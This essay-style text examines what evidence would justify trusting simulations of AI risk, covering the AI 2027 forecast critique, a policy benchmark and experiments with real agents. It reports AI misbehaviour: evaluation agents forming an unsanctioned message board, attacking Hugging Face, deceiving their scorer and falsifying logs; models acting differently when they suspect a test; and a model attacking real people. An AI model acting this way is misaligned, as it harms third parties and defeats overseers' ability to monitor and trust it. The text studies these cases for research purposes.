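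Funders can act on the weakest evidence, because a mistaken grant does far less harm than a mistaken law. They can also estimate roughly what better data is worth. In the example of the fragile market, research that raised the simulation's accuracy from 65% to 80% would be worth about 2.9 to the regulator, which is most of the improved simulation's value. For gradual disempowerment, one candidate from the model of AI hiring is data on how often firms go back to human decisions. A funder can pay for a survey to measure this without believing the model's figures.

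## Evidence that would justify trust in a simulation of AI risk

A funder can pay for a survey prompted by a model without believing the model. A regulator needs more evidence to justify using a model to limit how AI agents may connect. So does a laboratory that releases an agent because a simulated market stayed stable, and how much more evidence either needs depends on what the modeller claims.

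| Claim | Tests to ask for | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| "This could happen" | A second team rebuilds the model from its written description; someone relaxes the rule closest to the conclusion; real agents show the mechanism at least once | The second team gets a different result, or the result disappears when only the layout of a prompt changes |
| "This measure works better than that one" | The modellers register a predicted ranking before anyone runs the experiment; someone repeats it with newer AI models | The ranking is no better than an informed guess, or it reverses with the next AI model |
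| "This has a 10% chance of happening" | Many forecasts, scored against a simple baseline; past episodes that the modellers did not use | Events given a 10% chance happen 30% of the time, or too few have happened for anyone to tell |

The TRAILS audit scheme also requires more evidence for stronger claims, but it tests results for robustness rather than accuracy.

Rebuilding a model is a stricter check than rerunning its code, because the second team has to write its own program and may fill gaps in the description differently. In the six-firm example, all the firms decide at the same moment each quarter, and it takes four quarters for five of them to switch. A second programmer might let the firms decide one after another, from A to F, each seeing what the last one did. Five firms still switch, but all in the first quarter. The rebuilt model reproduces only the total, so nobody should quote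 the timing.

Someone has to try the measures to find out which works better. Suppose a simulation predicts which of two measures will work better in each of ten experiments. A person guessing at random would get seven or more right 17% of the time, but nine or more only 1% of the time, so seven correct predictions are weak evidence that the simulation predicts well. Even nine would not justify trust in the simulation if an expert who had never seen it also got nine right. The modellers should also register their predictions in advance, as was done for the AI-race experiment, because otherwise they can easily find a pattern that fits the results afterwards.

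Showing that a probability is small takes the most evidence. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a market of AI agents has less than a 1% chance of collapsing in any year. It would need about 300 years of trading without a collapse, in one market or added up across many, because even if the true risk were 1%, 300 years would pass without a collapse about 5% of the time.

### What one critic found in the AI 2027 model

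A well-known quantitative model of AI progress has already faced tests like these. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. A supporting forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The forecast came from a program of about 300 lines that repeatedly extends a growth curve, each time drawing most of its parameters at random from ranges the forecasters chose. The program is not an agent-based model, because it contains no actors that respond to one another.

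The curve tracks AI's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. It starts at 15 minutes in 2025. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a fixed doubling time, and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique after working through the code. The forecasters had described the second curve only in words, so the physicist wrote out its equation. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

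4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first ten doublings take 29 months, the next ten take 10, and all the rest together take five and a half. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. In one test, cutting the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds left the most likely arrival date in the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure largely determined the result, but the forecasters had given it no range of uncertainty.

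The physicist found other problems by equally simple means:

- The program assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research. Run backwards, this assumption implied that research had become about 66% faster since 2022. One of the forecasters had put the gain at 3% to 30%.
- The forecasters' preferred method appeared to rest partly on a curve fitted to benchmark scores. The program never used that curve. The forecasters entered their own dates, which differed from the fitted ones.
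- The program had not produced a widely shared graph of the forecast. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, agreed that the graph did not represent the model.
- Two curves with three parameters each fitted the 11 data points almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a few months.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo awarded the physicist $500 for pointing out mistakes and promised to correct most of them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, called their forecast the best available and challenged others to do better. Lifland had meanwhile revised the model. The new version gave the 10% figure a range, showed how results changed under different assumptions, and made his median about two years later, at 2030 in his preferred method. It also added equations, and the physicist complained that nobody had compared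 its output with past data.

The critique leaves the model with little value as a source of probabilities, but it doesn't rule out an early arrival. The physicist drew six curves that arguably fit the data, with arrival dates ranging from less than a year away to never, most of them within ten years. Calling an early arrival "a serious possibility" gives it a rough probability, which the model can't provide without a good way of choosing between those curves. The arrival date won't settle the dispute either, because an arrival in 2027 would also fit a plain exponential curve. With the doubling time of 2024–2025, that curve reached the lower of the forecasters' two thresholds in mid-2027.

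A critic of the group's related forecasts saw little value in arguing about parameter ranges, because a few basic assumptions decided the result, including that AI would set off an explosion of progress by improving its own software. Lifland answered that many of the simulated futures contained no such explosion, and that users could enter their own numbers. That is a fair answer about the parameters, but it doesn't help a user who doubts the equations.

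One outsider, working in spare time, found all this in 300 lines of code. A simulation of a civilisation would have far more code, and if language models played the actors, many of its rules would be impossible to read.

### Scoring simulated politics against the record

Reconstructing past episodes is a more systematic test. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, built one for simulations of AI policy. They collected 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents, and had people code 679 cases from cited evidence. A simulation has to predict whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether it helps or harms each one. This is hard because a measure can affect actors that its text never names. The October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips, for example, affected unnamed foundries, foreign toolmakers and governments. Simulations may learn from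 cases before 2024 and are tested on those from 2024 onwards.

The benchmark can also test whether simulating the actors separately improves the predictions. Given the same evidence, a language model can make a joint prediction for all the actors, or each actor can have its own agent, with or without messages between the agents. A model fine-tuned on past cases was the best at predicting who would gain and who would lose, and splitting the work among agents did not beat it.

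Le and colleagues argue that the agents add an account of the mechanism, such as what each member of a coalition offers and wants in return. They compare the coalitions with commitments on the public record, but they don't score the steps by which a policy is supposed to affect people, so the agents' negotiations are better treated as hypotheses. Anyone who simulates a society with language-model agents should include the same baseline, which is to ask the language model for the answer directly.

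### Running the agents instead of modelling them

Nobody can restart a country and change one law. Researchers can do something close to this with AI agents, which is the most hopeful argument for simulating AI risk. They can run the same population many times from the same starting point, change one rule, and read the agents' messages and often their reasoning. An experimental marketplace would allow a proper test of a simulation:

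1. Run 20 copies of a market in which real AI agents buy and sell, and fit the simulation to the results.
2. Publish the simulation's predictions for a change that nobody has tried, such as a trading halt, alongside a baseline of no effect.
3. Run 20 new copies with the change, and score both sets of predictions.
4. Repeat the experiment with the next generation of AI models, without refitting the simulation.

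A simulation that passed would let researchers extend the results from a hundred agents to a million, because written rules take much less computing power to run than language models. They would need to test that extrapolation too, for instance by fitting the simulation to markets of 100 agents and predicting what happens with 1,000.

Such experiments give less information about rare disasters than their number suggests. If all the agents run on one AI model, 300 calm markets may amount to little more than one observation of whether that model has a dangerous fault. In public networks of agents, such as Moltbook, the agents act in the real world rather than in an experiment, but outsiders can't rerun the network or see the instructions behind each post.

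The simulation could easily fail at the fourth step, because today's agents may not represent later ones. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task that tempts AI models to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A researcher who had tried this measure on the older model would have dismissed it. This tentative study covers a single task and took only a couple of days, but it shows how quickly a ranking of measures could go out of date.

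Gradual disempowerment would also unfold over years, as people change careers, vote and lose the habit of deciding things for themselves, and laboratory experiments cannot speed that up. Experiments could show how agents form groups, divide work and respond to limits, which can happen within days. The human half of the model would still need surveys and records collected over years.

### What 1,200 agents did

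One large experiment of this kind happened by accident in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research.

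Their findings give modellers something definite to reproduce.

| What happened | What a simulation would need to produce it |
|---|---|
| Agents created a channel that nobody had given them | Links that the agents can make for themselves |
| The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually ones that had been given impossible tasks by mistake | Agents in different situations, including accidental ones |
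| Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest | Goals beyond an agent's own score |
| One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active | Agents that can delegate |
| Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the attack quickly joined it | A strong response to what other agents are doing |

The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those launched. A modeller who simulated only typical agents, each with a task it could solve, might never have seen a message board form.

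The totals could also mislead. Membership of the board grew partly because agents found it and partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Activity on the attack fell on 12 July largely because many agents' runs had ended. An epidemic model fitted only to the number of active agents would count the launches as contagion and the endings as loss of interest. The logs are not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined.

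A simulation could have anticipated this episode only if it was complete before July 2026 and produced predictions that could have turned out wrong. A model in which every agent cares only about its own score, as in simple race models, could not have done so, because no agent would sacrifice its task for the others. Nor could a model in which the modeller fixes the links, because no new channel could appear. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov came closer in one respect with an imaginary electricity grid whose agents develop their own way of communicating, but they did not estimate how likely this was or how many agents would take part.

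The episode also surprised one of its investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong at the start. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, and that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. She thought they had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks, but most wanted to learn how the scoring worked. She had not expected them to make sacrifices for one another or to work so hard at altering their records. Cotra was trying to explain something that had already happened, which is usually easier than forecasting it.

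A modeller can now use the episode as a test case, but only with care. Reports of it are public, so future language models may have been trained on them. It is also a single case, which proves that agents can organise themselves on this scale but provides very little evidence about how often they will.

### Agents that suspect a test

The agents on the message board knew they were being evaluated and put much of their effort into deceiving the automated scorer. An agent that buys office supplies for a company may have no such scorer. More generally, agents that suspect they are being tested may act differently than they would at work, and an artificial society can look very much like a test.

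AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), cites these audit figures and objects that Anthropic revealed little about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

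That missing information can matter more than the overall rate of bad behaviour. Suppose agents suspect a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and misbehave in 30 runs. If all 30 are among the 40 runs without suspicion, unsuspecting agents misbehave 75% of the time. If none are, 40 runs are still too few to rule out a true rate as high as 7% for unsuspecting agents. The 40 runs may also be unusual, since something about them kept the agents from becoming suspicious.

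It would help modellers to know the direction of the bias. Fable 5.2 behaved better when it suspected a test, as many people expect AI models to do. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. The tasks were long ones in which an agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured did. Naming the right objective and naming the wrong one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

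The two results may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour. Agents' beliefs about a simulation's purpose may therefore matter more than whether they recognise it as a simulation. A modeller could give the agents several explanations of its purpose and see whether the result changes. A better check is to track the gap between evaluations and real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. For example, a modeller could check whether agents in a simulated market accept a first offer, or refer a decision to a person, as often as records show they do in a real market.

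Test awareness weakens claims that something is possible less than it weakens other claims. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

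That is good advice, since a model that wrongly concludes that people are simulated can hurt them. But misbehaviour in a simulation shows only that the behaviour can happen. Given the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, agents may misbehave at a different rate at work. Good behaviour in a simulation is even weaker evidence, since agents may behave well because they suspect a test.

### Would informal arguments pass the same tests?

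Many scenarios and informal arguments would fail these tests too, as defenders of simulation can point out. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack "feels like" more than half the way to an AI takeover. That distance can't be measured, so no observation could show that she is wrong. Evaluators could, however, test her forecast that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment of themselves inside an AI company.

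The standard of evidence should depend on the claim, whether it comes from a program or an essay. The argument for gradual disempowerment describes a way in which people could lose influence, and readers can check each step. Anyone who used it to put the probability of that outcome at 30% would need the same record of successful forecasts as a modeller. One reader of the AI 2027 dispute similarly argued that the forecast might be good enough to show that nobody should dismiss 2027 without considering it, but not to justify moving a large share of the world's charitable money into preparing for it.

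Lifland and Kokotajlo asked what people should base their decisions on if not the best model available. The physicist recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. That is the right answer when such a plan exists and its drawbacks are acceptable. A value-of-information calculation may then show that no available forecast would change the choice. Without such a plan, somebody has to make a judgement, with or without a model.

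One advantage of a program over an essay is that critics can run it. Because the forecasters had published their method and code, the physicist could show that the curve reached infinity after 45 months. An essay that simply named 2027 would have been much harder to refute. But pages of figures can also persuade readers who cannot check them, as one critic of the AI Futures Project's forecasts feared.

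Informal judgement can also serve as the baseline. Modellers, scenario writers and a panel of experts could each record predictions before the next large evaluation with many agents. They could predict how many agents will contact one another without permission, how many will join any joint project, and which of two safeguards will reduce those numbers more. They could check their predictions within weeks.
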